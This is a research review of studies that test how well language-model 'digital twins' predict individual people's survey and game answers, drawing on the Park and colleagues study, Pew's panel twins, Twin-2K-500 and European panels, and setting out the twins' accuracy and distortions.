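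People are inconsistent in these games too. When 200 participants played a second time, they made the same choice only 53% of the time, so even a very good twin would make many mistakes. But participants who gave or contributed more in the first round also tended to do so in the second, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the games. The interview twins' choices had a correlation of 0.11 with those of their subjects. Some people are reliably more generous or trusting than others, and the twins mostly failed to identify them.

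None of the transcripts stated how the participant would play, and a language model that searched them found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but may not show how those values turn into behaviour when money and reputation are at stake. They propose asking people how they would divide money in hypothetical cases, or recording, with consent, what people do on their computers. Until someone shows that either method works, a good score on survey questions is not evidence that a twin can predict choices with real stakes.

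### The experiments

In the five experiments, unlike the other tests, each person saw only part of the material and the results were group averages. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and the researchers measured how many chose to give their views on blame and punishment. The others concerned reactions to an unfair decision, the benefits of stepping into a quarrel between friends, willingness to harm a stranger for money, and the effect of power on trust.

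Participants showed the expected effect in four of the five experiments. The twins also showed those four effects, but the effects were much too large. Measured in standard deviations, the typical effect was 4.9 times its true size with combined twins and 8.2 times with demographic simulations. In the experiment on power and trust, all 513 demographic simulations in one group chose the same option, while only one of the 539 in the other group did.

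A researcher who planned a study on the basis of the interview twins would recruit between 3 and 20 people for each group in the four experiments with clear effects, when detecting the real effects would take between 21 and 145. (For one of these experiments, in which everyone saw both versions, the numbers are totals.)

The twins did better at showing which effects were larger. Across the five experiments, the combined twins' effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, but with so few experiments, plausible values for that correlation range from 0.22 to 0.99. The fifth experiment tested whether people are more willing to harm a stranger for money after reading a description of him that leaves out personal details. Participants showed no clear effect, and neither did the interview twins or the combined twins, but the demographic simulations did.

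### Eight ways in which the twins were distorted

A twin may get most of a person's answers right and still make her views look more typical of her party than they are. To measure such errors, Park and colleagues compared the twins with the participants as whole groups on eight measures. They then calculated how much the combined twins narrowed the gap between demographic simulations and real people.

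| Distortion | What the number means | Demographic simulations | Combined twins | Participants | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression | Spread of answers relative to participants' answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distributional distance | How far answers would have to move to match participants' overall pattern, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
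| Over-constraint | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Dimensionality collapse | Share of the variation in answers that a single dimension accounts for | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Effect size inflation | Size of experimental effects relative to participants' effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
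| Hyper-rationality | Excess of choices that earn the player more money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The researchers summarize the last column by its median, 53.5%. Interviews alone closed a median of 42% of the gap, and surveys alone closed 40%. The trained Qwen model closed 69%.

However, the median doesn't show how bad the worst result was. On hyper-rationality, the combined twins were slightly further from people than the demographic simulations were. The other seven distortions shrank by roughly half, but none disappeared.

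The measures of how opinions correlate matter most for individual alignment. Real people's political attitudes correlated with their ideology at 0.26 on average, so you can infer fairly little about most of a person's opinions from knowing that she is conservative. In the combined twins, the average correlation was 0.38. The twins were still more consistently partisan than real people, though much less so than simulations based only on demographics.

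Some of the distortion comes from prediction itself. A predictor that always gives the likeliest answer rarely chooses unusual ones, so its answers vary less than people's. The decision trees' answers also varied less, with 0.85 times the spread of participants' answers, about the same as the combined twins'. But the trees exaggerated the links between questions less than the twins did, so the language model seems to have added some of that exaggeration.

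### How an interview helps a model predict survey answers

The researchers propose two explanations for the interview twins' success. The simpler one is retrieval, in which the model finds an answer the person gave while talking about something else. A participant asked about her health might say she is too ill to work, which also answers a survey question about employment.

The other is inference. One survey question asks whether the participant has a supervisor at work. If a participant says in the interview only that he is enrolled in school, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. Other inferences are less certain, such as predicting someone's view of the death penalty from her remark that she is very liberal on almost everything.

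The team had Claude Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants against the 150 survey questions to see how often the transcripts stated or implied the answers. They did so for about 40% of answers overall, but the share was much higher for facts and behaviour (70%) than for political attitudes (26%) or social and moral attitudes (24%), which helps to explain why the interview twins were weaker on opinions. Because Claude both made the predictions and judged what a transcript implied, these percentages depend partly on its own idea of a reasonable inference.

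The team also tested the two explanations by removing survey questions. For 59 participants, a smaller model checked each survey question against each interview answer, about 21,500 pairs per person. The researchers then removed the questions that the interviews were most likely to answer and scored the twins on the rest. Interview twins became less accurate as these questions were removed, while demographic simulations, which never had the transcripts, did not.

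But the interview twins kept much of their lead. After the team removed the 30 questions most open to retrieval, the twins still led the demographic simulations by 0.095 in normalized accuracy. Removing another 30 most open to inference reduced the lead to 0.080. These figures probably describe the older GPT-4o twins, since the demographic score reported for this test matches GPT-4o's and not Claude's. In the analysis of 200 transcripts, interview twins were also about five points more accurate than demographic simulations on questions whose answers the transcripts neither stated nor clearly implied.

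Nobody has fully explained this remaining advantage. The participants' way of speaking seems to contribute little, because twins that received only a bullet-point summary of the interview scored 68.7%, almost as high as twins with the full transcript. A more likely explanation, which the study did not test, is that many small details, each too weak to count as a basis for inference, together give the model useful information about the person.

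### Limits and commercial interests

The results may depend on the model, since the distortions differed between the two models the team used. With GPT-4o, even demographic simulations gave answers nearly as varied as people's, so there was little lost variation for interviews to restore. Anthropic can also change or withdraw Claude Opus 5.5. All interviews and surveys were in English. The team chose experiments whose effects should be visible with 1,000 participants or fewer, so it is unclear how well twins would reproduce small effects. The distortion measures also show that accurate twins of individuals do not guarantee an accurate picture of the population.

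Park and colleagues conclude that their findings do not establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. Several of them have a financial interest in the technology. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst, who joined the team for the revision, co-founded Prior Foundry, which simulates populations. The researchers designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

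## What has Pew's American Trends Panel shown about matching individual respondents?

Researchers have tested language models on American Trends Panel data since at least 2023, first on the opinions of groups and then on those of single respondents. The early work suggested that a person's past answers help a model predict their other answers. In 2026 Pew Research Center built a digital twin for each of several thousand panelists. But Pew mainly reported errors in population percentages, which are only indirect evidence of how often a twin agreed with its own panelist.

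### What a standing panel offers

Unlike most polls, which survey a person once, a standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can describe someone with answers from one survey and test the description against answers from a later one. The gap in time matters because the survey twins in the study by Park and colleagues were somewhat less accurate when the team scored them on answers from another day.

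Panelists also tend to keep answering surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of the 4,069 panelists invited to a June 2026 survey took part, or 86%. Pew recruits panelists by writing to a random sample of home addresses.

Pew Research Center also repeats some questions. Between the start of 2025 and May 2026, it asked panelists seven times whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Repeated questions like this could serve as a rough retest, although months may pass between them and opinions can change in that time. Trump's approval fell from 47% to 34% over that period.

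The panel's main drawback for building twins is that it records little about the reasons for panelists' answers. Its questionnaires measure public opinion, so each panelist's record consists mostly of choices from fixed lists.

### From groups to single respondents

The best-known early test built on the panel, OpinionQA, concerned groups. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 of the panel's multiple-choice questions. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, among Americans as a whole and within 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from those of the groups about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the gap.

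OpinionQA compares only totals, but the underlying panel data link each answer to a respondent. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon used these links in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023). They found that people's demographics and ideology did not reliably predict their opinions, so they also gave the model some of each respondent's past answers. This raised accuracy on other questions by up to 7 percentage points. Choosing the past answers most relevant to the question was especially useful.

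Their models date from 2023, so the accuracy levels are now only of historical interest. But respondents' past answers still help predict their responses, as Park and colleagues' survey twins show.

*PrimeX* (2025) put panel questions to 858 new respondents in the United States and asked them to explain some of their opinions in writing, which the panel's fixed answer lists don't capture. The respondents also completed a questionnaire about their general view of the world, such as whether they see it as safe or dangerous. Both the written reasons and the worldview answers helped language models personalise their predictions.

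Suppose two people oppose a tax on sugary drinks, one because poor families would pay most of it and the other because she dislikes the state telling people what to eat. A model given only their answers can't tell them apart. If it is also given their reasons, it can predict that the second is more likely to oppose a ban on smoking in parks. But the 858 respondents in PrimeX weren't members of Pew's panel, so PrimeX lacks the panel's long series of answers from the same people.

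### One twin for each panelist

Pollsters are interested in digital twins partly because real respondents are hard to reach. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study by the polling company Verasight, reports that only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Gallup has also begun to look into the technology.

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really* (2026), Pew Research Center compared twins' answers with people's real answers to three of its own surveys. It measured average error as the difference, in percentage points, between the share of twins and the share of people who chose an answer.

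| Survey in 2026 | Panelists with a twin | When the twins answered | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6,700 | March and April | 11.3 points |
| March | 3,398 | March 30 to April 2 | 14.7 points |
| April | 4,981 | April 27 to May 1 | 11.2 points |

The twins began each survey the day after the panelists finished it, so that opinions had little time to change. The January survey was the exception, because the team used it to test different ways of building the twins.

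Each twin started from a standard profile. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2026) lists its contents, which include age, race, income, religion, household size, place of residence, whether the person had lived in the same house a year earlier, and whether and how they voted in 2024.

The team also added 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political values that all these panelists had taken. According to Pew Research Center, some answers concerned general attitudes, such as whether most people can be trusted, while others concerned specific issues, including transgender athletes, Social Security benefits and the growing use of AI.

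The last component was an "expert reflection", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1, acting as a social scientist, wrote down what each profile seemed to imply but did not state. For example, it inferred that a young graduate who lived in a city and was online almost constantly had contact with a wide range of digital networks and news sources.

Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the survey as that person, one question at a time. Each twin received the same version of the questionnaire as its panelist, in the same language and with the questions and answer options in the same order. After each question, the software added the twin's answer to the prompt so that later answers would be consistent with it.

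This feedback may have made some errors worse. If Tom's twin wrongly says early on that he approves of the president, that answer may bias its later prediction of whether he thinks the president is honest. In a test of individual alignment, researchers could instead reveal the panelist's real answer after each prediction. This would prevent errors from building up and show whether the twin learns from its mistakes.

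The prompt in Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2026) also suits a simulated poll better than a test of individuals. Pew told the model that people with the same profile may answer differently and that a real person may be ignorant or mistaken. It also asked the model to allow for survey-takers' habits, such as being swayed by the order of the options. These instructions could make the twins look more varied as a group. But unless the variation matches real differences between panelists, it makes individual predictions worse, and a tester would do better to ask for each person's most likely answer.

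### How far the twins' percentages were off

Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' percentages differed from the panelists' by an average of 12 points. On about 28% of the questions, the average difference exceeded 15 points. The abortion question in Pew Research Center's January survey was fairly typical:

| Abortion should be | Panelists | Twins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% | 10 points |
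| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% | 12 points |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% | 9 points |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 11 points |

Sampling can't explain such gaps, since the twins represented the same people who had answered the survey. Inconsistency is not a good explanation either. Many panelists would change some answers if they took the survey again, but changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out in the totals. Errors of this size suggest that the twins' answers were biased in particular directions. Trying out the set-up on the January survey doesn't seem to have given it much of an advantage, because the error in April was about the same.

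### What the percentages reveal about individuals

The most important figure for individual alignment would be how often a twin chose the same answer as its own panelist. Pew Research Center's summary does not include this figure, and neither do its chapters on factual knowledge and the diversity of opinion. The team could calculate it, because each twin corresponds to a particular panelist.

The percentages do put limits on this figure. On abortion, the twins could have matched at most 78% of panelists (13% + 37% + 28% + 0%). If the model had distributed the same answers among the twins at random, about 31% would have matched. The real figure is probably between the two, but the percentages aren't enough to calculate it.

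The same calculation works for any question. Each wrong answer raises the share for one option and lowers it for another, so the percentage of twins that were wrong is at least half the sum of the differences. If the average error is 12 points, at least 12% of twins were wrong on a question with two options, and at least 24% on a question with four. Many more could have been wrong, because individual mistakes can cancel out.

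The limits become much tighter when nearly all the twins agree. In the surveys, 42% of people thought that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, but Pew Research Center found that 98% of twins gave this answer. Only 40% to 44% of twins can therefore have matched their panelists. Because the twins' answers barely varied, they also gave almost no information about which panelists thought otherwise.

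Trump's own voters are an even clearer case. According to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), 84% of his 2024 voters approved of his performance in January 2026, but 99% of their Opus twins did. So at least nine in ten of the Trump voters who did not approve, contrary to what their vote suggested, must have had a twin that did.

### Answers that no twin chose

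Pew Research Center found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer option that no twin chose, while every option was chosen by at least one real panelist. When twins answered, 66% of the questions had an option with less than 1% support, compared with 1% of the questions when panelists answered.

When no twin chooses an option, every panelist who chose it has a twin that is wrong. This happened to all the panelists who thought abortion should be illegal in every case, about one in nine, and to everyone who said "honest" or "mentally sharp" described Trump very well. Between a tenth and a quarter of Americans chose "very well" for such phrases, but none of the twins did. Tuning an assistant to satisfy these twins would not teach it what people with these views want.

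The problem also appeared outside politics, in questions about sleep. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less, or ten hours or more, while 7% of real people did. Asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, 77% of twins answered "some days", more than twice the share among real people. The standard profile contains nothing about sleep, so the model had little relevant information and apparently gave most people a moderate answer.

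Moving all the answers away from the middle would not reliably correct this, because some of the twins' answers were already too extreme. The twins were more likely than people to call most of 13 national problems "very big". About 97% of the twins of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43% of Hispanic adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes exaggerated differences between demographic groups as a general tendency. A twin's answers may therefore reflect what the model associates with the person's group, even when the profile contains dozens of the person's own answers.

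### Twins that know too much

The surveys included 13 questions with correct answers, on subjects such as the US Constitution and the NATO alliance. People got about half of them right on average, while the twins got about 80% right. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), 52% of Americans correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 98% of twins. At least 46% of twins therefore got this question right when their own panelists did not.

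The prompt had described ignorance and mistakes as realistic, but when the model did portray someone as not knowing an answer, it almost always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer. Real people often hold false beliefs, and this matters when an assistant has to explain something. If Daniel is confident but wrong about how nursing-home fees work, an assistant needs to correct him, not just add information. A twin that either describes the fees correctly or says "not sure" would not show whether the assistant does this.

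The twins also gave definite opinions too often. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%, so someone with no settled view on an issue will often have a twin with a definite one.

### Events that the model had missed

The prompt did not supply news from after the model's training data ended, and Pew Research Center found that the twins often failed on questions about recent events. For example, 48% of twins approved of American strikes in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran that began in February 2026, compared with 36% of people. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 93% of twins approved, compared with 67% of people. Among Democrats, 9% of both twins and people approved, but 94% of twins thought the conflict would leave the Iranian people worse off, compared with 56% of people.

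How much people had heard about data centers was also hard to guess. About a quarter of Americans had heard a lot and another quarter had heard nothing, while 94% of twins had heard "a little". About half the public gave that answer, so the twins can have matched at most about 55% of panelists.

Trump's approval shows the effect of time more directly, falling from 37% in January to 34% in April while the twins gave 46% in both surveys. The twins of Democrats were close to the real figures. Almost all the error came from the twins of Republicans, whose approval stayed at 88% while real Republicans' fell to 69%. The earlier answers in the profiles came from 2025, when more Republicans approved of Trump. The model may have relied too heavily on those answers or on what it had learned about his supporters.

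More recent information would probably help but would not solve the whole problem. More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier surveys, many with a long published history, and the average error on these was also 12 points. The error did not depend on how much opinion had changed over the years. A tester who tells the twins the latest news would still need to find out how each person reacted to it, because the model can't infer that from how the public used to answer.

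### Two models, two sets of twins

The team also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1 in place of Opus, keeping the same profiles and reflections. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1's average error was 13.3 points and Opus's was 11.4. The overall scores were fairly similar, but Pew Research Center found that the models did well on almost entirely different questions. No topic stood out as a strength of either model.

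Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists 23 questions on which at least one model had an average error of 5 points or less. Their topics include the cost of housing, police searches and whether people enjoy political arguments. Nothing obvious separates them from the questions the models got wrong, so a tester could not easily have predicted which answers to trust.

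GPT-5.1's twins tended to choose the ends of a scale, and Opus's tended to choose the middle. Among Trump's 2024 voters, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 88% of GPT-5.1's twins and 46% of Opus's. Among Republicans, 38% thought Republicans in Congress have an obligation to support Trump's policies, compared with 73% of GPT-5.1's twins and 19% of Opus's. Both models had the same information about the same panelists, so the differences between their twins came from the models.

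A model can estimate a survey's percentages more accurately without matching more of its respondents. On one question, 69% of Americans surveyed were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, as were 70% of Opus's twins and all of GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1's estimate of public opinion was therefore far off, but its twins must have matched about 69% of panelists. Opus's twins could have matched anywhere from 39% to 99%, and would have matched about 58% if their answers had been distributed at random. Opus may well have been better at telling satisfied people from dissatisfied ones, but confirming that would require comparing each twin with its panelist.

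### How much the set-up may explain

Pew Research Center acknowledges that a better model might reduce the errors. Park and colleagues used a later version of Claude, but they scored individual answers rather than population percentages, so nobody can tell from the two studies alone which set of twins was better. They found distortions similar to Pew's, including answers that varied too little and followed party lines too closely, which suggests that newer models still have the problem.

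Both models in the Pew experiment ran at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much a model works through a question before it answers. More reasoning might have helped, but the evidence is mixed. Park and colleagues saw no improvement from longer reasoning in a small trial. Kinzinger (2026), who built twins from a long-running German survey, found that explicit reasoning improved the correlation between the order of the predicted answers and the order of the real ones, but did not make more predictions exactly right. A higher setting might therefore help twins rank respondents by how strongly they agree, even if it doesn't help them choose the correct option more often.

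The expert reflections may have helped by connecting details that a model would otherwise overlook, or harmed by adding generalisations about young city-dwellers or churchgoers to a profile that contains a real person's answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 did just as well without similar notes. The main results of the Pew experiment come from a single set-up that combined all the components, so they do not show what each one contributed.

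The choice of questions may have made the test harder. Pew Research Center tried to include a range of subjects, but most of the questions were political, and the interview twins of Park and colleagues did poorly on political attitudes. But the profiles held an unusual amount of political information, which should have helped. The twins' poor answers about sleep suggest that a less political survey might not have produced better results, at least with the same profiles.

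The researchers also note that a model usually estimates public opinion more accurately when asked directly for the percentages than when it plays each respondent in turn. They chose twins to see where the model went wrong. AI can therefore estimate a poll with less than the 12-point error, but a direct estimate of the percentages would not predict any particular panelist's answers.

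## What do purpose-built surveys and other long-running panels add?

Researchers who design a survey for building twins can decide in advance which answers to hold back, and can repeat those questions to measure how consistent people are. The American survey Twin-2K-500 does both. Its twins scored about 72% on the survey's held-out tasks, but when researchers asked the same people new questions, the twins were barely more accurate than a model given no information about those people. In older panels from the Netherlands, Germany and other European countries, twins did well when the held-out questions resembled the ones they had already been given, which helps explain the difference.

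### Twin-2K-500

Toubia and five co-authors recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and aimed to match the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. In early 2025, participants answered three waves of questions about a week apart and a fourth two weeks later. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave, 2,058 completed all four, which took them 2.42 hours on average. The first three waves contain 500 questions.

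| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 14 | Age, income, religion, political party |
| Personality and values | 279 | Big Five traits, empathy, anxiety, concern for the environment |
| Cognitive ability | 85 | Logic puzzles, numeracy, financial literacy |
| Economic preferences | 34 | Patience, attitude to risk, sharing money in games |
| Judgement experiments | 48 | Sunk costs, the effect of wording on risky choices |
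| Purchases | 40 | Whether to buy a product at a given price |

The fourth wave repeated the judgement experiments and the purchases, 88 questions in all, and showed each participant the same versions as before. The researchers held out these questions and gave the twins the rest. This split suits a study of decision-making better than a test of individual alignment, because the questions about values are in the twins' input, not in the test. A tester could hold out the values questions instead, but the fourth wave did not repeat them, so there would be no measure of how consistently people answer them.

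Predictions on yes-or-no questions are scored as right or wrong, while near misses on other questions get partial credit. For example, a twin that predicts 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. By this measure, twins running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, were 71.72% accurate, and participants' own answers were 81.72% consistent between waves. Toubia and his co-authors report a normalized accuracy of 87.67%.

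Partial credit inflates these figures. Random guessing scored 59.17%, which would be about 72% after the same normalization. The figures also can't be compared with the 69.4% that Park and colleagues reported, which counts only exact matches. And they combine accuracy in predicting what most people would answer with accuracy in predicting what sets one person apart. A later reanalysis of the same data separates the two.

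Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the test with six other models, some of them newer, and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that did too. Most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins therefore captured differences between people much less well than their accuracy suggests.

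In one of the judgement experiments, participants said whether they would accept a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it, to prevent a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of participants refused, compared with 4% of the twins. Roughly nine in ten of the people who refused must therefore have had a twin that accepted. In five of the models that Zhang and Ma tested, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused.

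### New questions for the same people

Many of the held-out tasks in Twin-2K-500 are famous experiments that are probably in language models' training data. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the participants back for 19 new studies, many with previously unpublished questions. They preregistered the studies, recording what they would measure before collecting the data. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The 164 outcomes included how willing people were to share a particular article, how likely they were to apply for a particular job, and what they thought of algorithms that screen job applicants.

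Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 and received one person's answers to all 500 questions. The researchers compared the twins with the same model given only the person's 14 background answers, and with the model given nothing about the person.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Background answers only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
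| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full survey history made the twins 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the plain model. Their advantage over the background answers was too small to distinguish from zero. The correlations, calculated across people for each outcome and then averaged, improved more clearly but remained weak. (The plain model's correlation is above zero only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

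Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate how much they lack control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both, while twins with the full history might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second set shows which person feels less in control. For an assistant deciding how to treat someone, that person's actual level often matters as much as whether it is above or below someone else's.

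The correlations are apparently weak partly because the survey history contains limited information about these particular outcomes, although a different method might extract more. The researchers trained decision trees on the same 500 answers together with other participants' answers to the new questions. Even with 650 people in the training data, the trees' average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched trees trained on about 180 people in correlation, but only those trained on about 75 in accuracy.

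Changing the model did not help much either. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. These results don't suggest that a stronger model alone would solve the problem, though newer models might do better.

Correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills, personality and people's dealings with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a person look good. In those cases the twins tended to give the more respectable answer. The twin of someone who admits to an unpopular view in a survey may therefore not express that view.

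### Five distortions in the twins' answers

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors. They had not preregistered specific predictions about these patterns, so the findings are exploratory, but several match what Park and colleagues and Pew Research Center found with other data.

The twins were too alike, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the plain model's answer and 0.252 away from the answer of the person it represented. Part of the gap between those two distances is expected, because two predictions are usually closer to each other than to a real answer.

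Where the twins departed from the plain model, they seemed to rely heavily on demographics, which the researchers call stereotyping. A twin's answers were only 0.132 away from those of a model given just the person's background, even though the twin also had hundreds of answers about personality, thinking and preferences. The same caution applies to this comparison. The better evidence for stereotyping is that these answers hardly improved accuracy.

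The third distortion is representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A developer who tests an assistant on the twins could therefore get less reliable results for a very conservative participant than for a moderate one, and an average score would hide the difference.

The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. They were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the answers of the people the twins represented, and treated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. The twins were also more likely to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, yet when rating creativity they marked ideas down for coming from humans. The bias towards technology is especially concerning if twins are to judge AI systems, because they may approve of an assistant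 that their subjects would distrust.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. In a study of fees and surcharges, the twins tended to give correct answers that people did not know. In a newly designed experiment, they also failed to show a default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. They showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment, probably because the model's training data described that experiment. A twin that reproduces a famous human bias may therefore only be repeating a published result.

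### A Dutch panel with a cutoff in 2023

Like Pew's panel, the LISS panel surveys the same people for years. Its members come from a random sample of Dutch households. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the panel to build twins from old answers and score them on later ones. From 6,276 people with usable answers from both before and after the start of 2023, they selected 500 for each of two tests. They preserved the mix of gender, age and household type but favoured people who had answered the most questions.

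LISS regularly repeats core questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics, and also runs one-off surveys on narrower topics. In one test, the researchers gave the model people's earlier core answers and had it predict their answers to one-off surveys. In the other, they did the reverse. The model therefore could not simply repeat a person's answers from the previous round of the same questionnaire.

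More information about a person improved predictions only slightly. In the test on core questions, GPT-5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person and 50.7% with 34 background facts. A written profile of the person's earlier answers raised this to 52.1%, and adding the earlier answers most relevant to each question raised it to 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest exact-match score, at 53.6%.

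The personas were much better at reproducing the overall pattern of answers to a question. On a measure where 0 means two distributions are identical, GPT-5.4 improved from 0.530 without personal information to 0.306 with the fullest persona. Part of that gain was probably easy to achieve, because without personal information the model receives the same prompt 500 times and will tend to repeat its answer. The closest matches were on family and household, politics and values, and religion. The personas did worst on social integration, leisure and personality, where answers depend more on personal experience.

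The good result for politics conflicts with the American studies, in which political questions were among the hardest, but the measures differ. Jia and colleagues ranked topics by how well the personas matched the distribution of answers, while the weak results of Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues are for individuals' answers. Dutch political questions may also be more or less predictable than American ones.

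How much people disagreed on a question best predicted whether a persona would match its person. Personas did well when most people gave similar answers and when the person usually answered as others did. They did worst with people who gave rare answers, where information about the individual matters most to an assistant. When the researchers grouped people by similar answers and did the same with the personas, the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common in nearly every setting.

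Accuracy was about the same for men and women, and across age groups and household types. This is compatible with the representation bias in Twin-2K-500, which concerned education, income, politics and religious attendance.

### German household data and European retirement data

Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained much stronger results from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households since 1984. They used 500 people and 949 questions from the 2023 wave. Each twin could receive 38 background answers and up to 728 others, and predicted the remaining 183. The panel's licence bars researchers from sending the data to commercial models, so they used three open-weight models that run on a single processor.

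The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses, and the best average correlation was 0.590, about three times the correlation for the new questions in Twin-2K-500. Accuracy for one model, Qwen 3, rose from about 65% with no information about the person to 70.6% with background answers and 76.2% with all the available information. Its correlation nearly doubled between the last two conditions, from 0.265 to 0.504, so detailed answers helped the model tell people apart in this panel.

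The type of question probably explains much of the difference from Twin-2K-500. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the 183 held-out questions at random from the same questionnaire, after removing near-duplicates, so many of them concern the same parts of life as the answers the twin received. Most are about work, income, housing, education or migration, and only about seven cover attitudes, values or personality. Knowing someone's job and household helps a good deal in predicting her income and housing, but less in predicting whether she would trust a hiring algorithm. The study is therefore good evidence that twins can fill gaps in a person's record, but weak evidence that they can predict opinions on a new subject.

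More questions helped, but the last quarter of them added little to the correlation. Randomly chosen questions worked just as well as those on which people differ most, which the researchers had expected to be the most useful.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower set of opinions, on attitudes to retirement. It drew participants in France, Germany and Spain from the 2021–2022 wave of the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which covers people aged 50 and over. The full wave includes 69,448 people in 28 countries. Each twin received about 175 of the person's answers, while a comparison model received only seven facts, such as age, income and marital status. Both answered five questions on how far ahead people look, how much financial risk they accept and how much they know about money, with at least about 1,000 twins for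 each question.

Twins with the full answers came closer to the real spread of opinion than the demographic versions, which clustered around the average, answered too many knowledge questions correctly and too rarely chose "don't know". The twins with the full answers had the same faults to a lesser degree.

The researchers also tried to reproduce an American study of retirement saving, this time with twins built from the 2004 General Social Survey. In the original study, how much looking ahead affected saving depended on a person's knowledge and tolerance for risk. Only the fuller twins showed significant interactions among these factors, and some of those differed from the original in size or direction. Because the twins did not represent the original participants, this result is evidence about population patterns, not individual accuracy. Most of the researchers work for the insurer AXA,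 and two of the others also worked on the study by Park and colleagues.

Long panels also let researchers test whether a twin responds to the date. Zhang and Ma used COVID-Dynamic, a many-wave survey run during the pandemic, and gave the models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. This changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less for three of the four models. The models' training data already covered the pandemic, so news might still help with the recent events that Pew's twins missed. But supplying the date was not enough to make the twins reflect how people felt at the time.

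### Full transcript, summary or structured profile

The 500 answers in Twin-2K-500 run to about 128,000 characters per person, so researchers have tried shorter formats. In the largest comparison, Kinzinger and Hartmann gave the models either the original questions and answers or a prose summary written by a language model. When the twins had all the available material, the original answers gave higher accuracy with every model, with or without explicit reasoning, by 0.3 to 9.8 percentage points. This result is well supported for small open models. However, the original answers did not consistently make the twins better at telling people apart, since the correlation rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three.

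How well a summary works on Twin-2K-500 depends on what it contains. Toubia and his co-authors found that replacing the full text with a summary lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%. But Peng and colleagues found very similar performance with a summary a tenth as long as the full history. Their summary gave calculated scores and showed how each compared with other people's, such as a person's percentile for extraversion. A model can't work out that comparison from one person's answers, which may be why their summary performed about as well as the full history.

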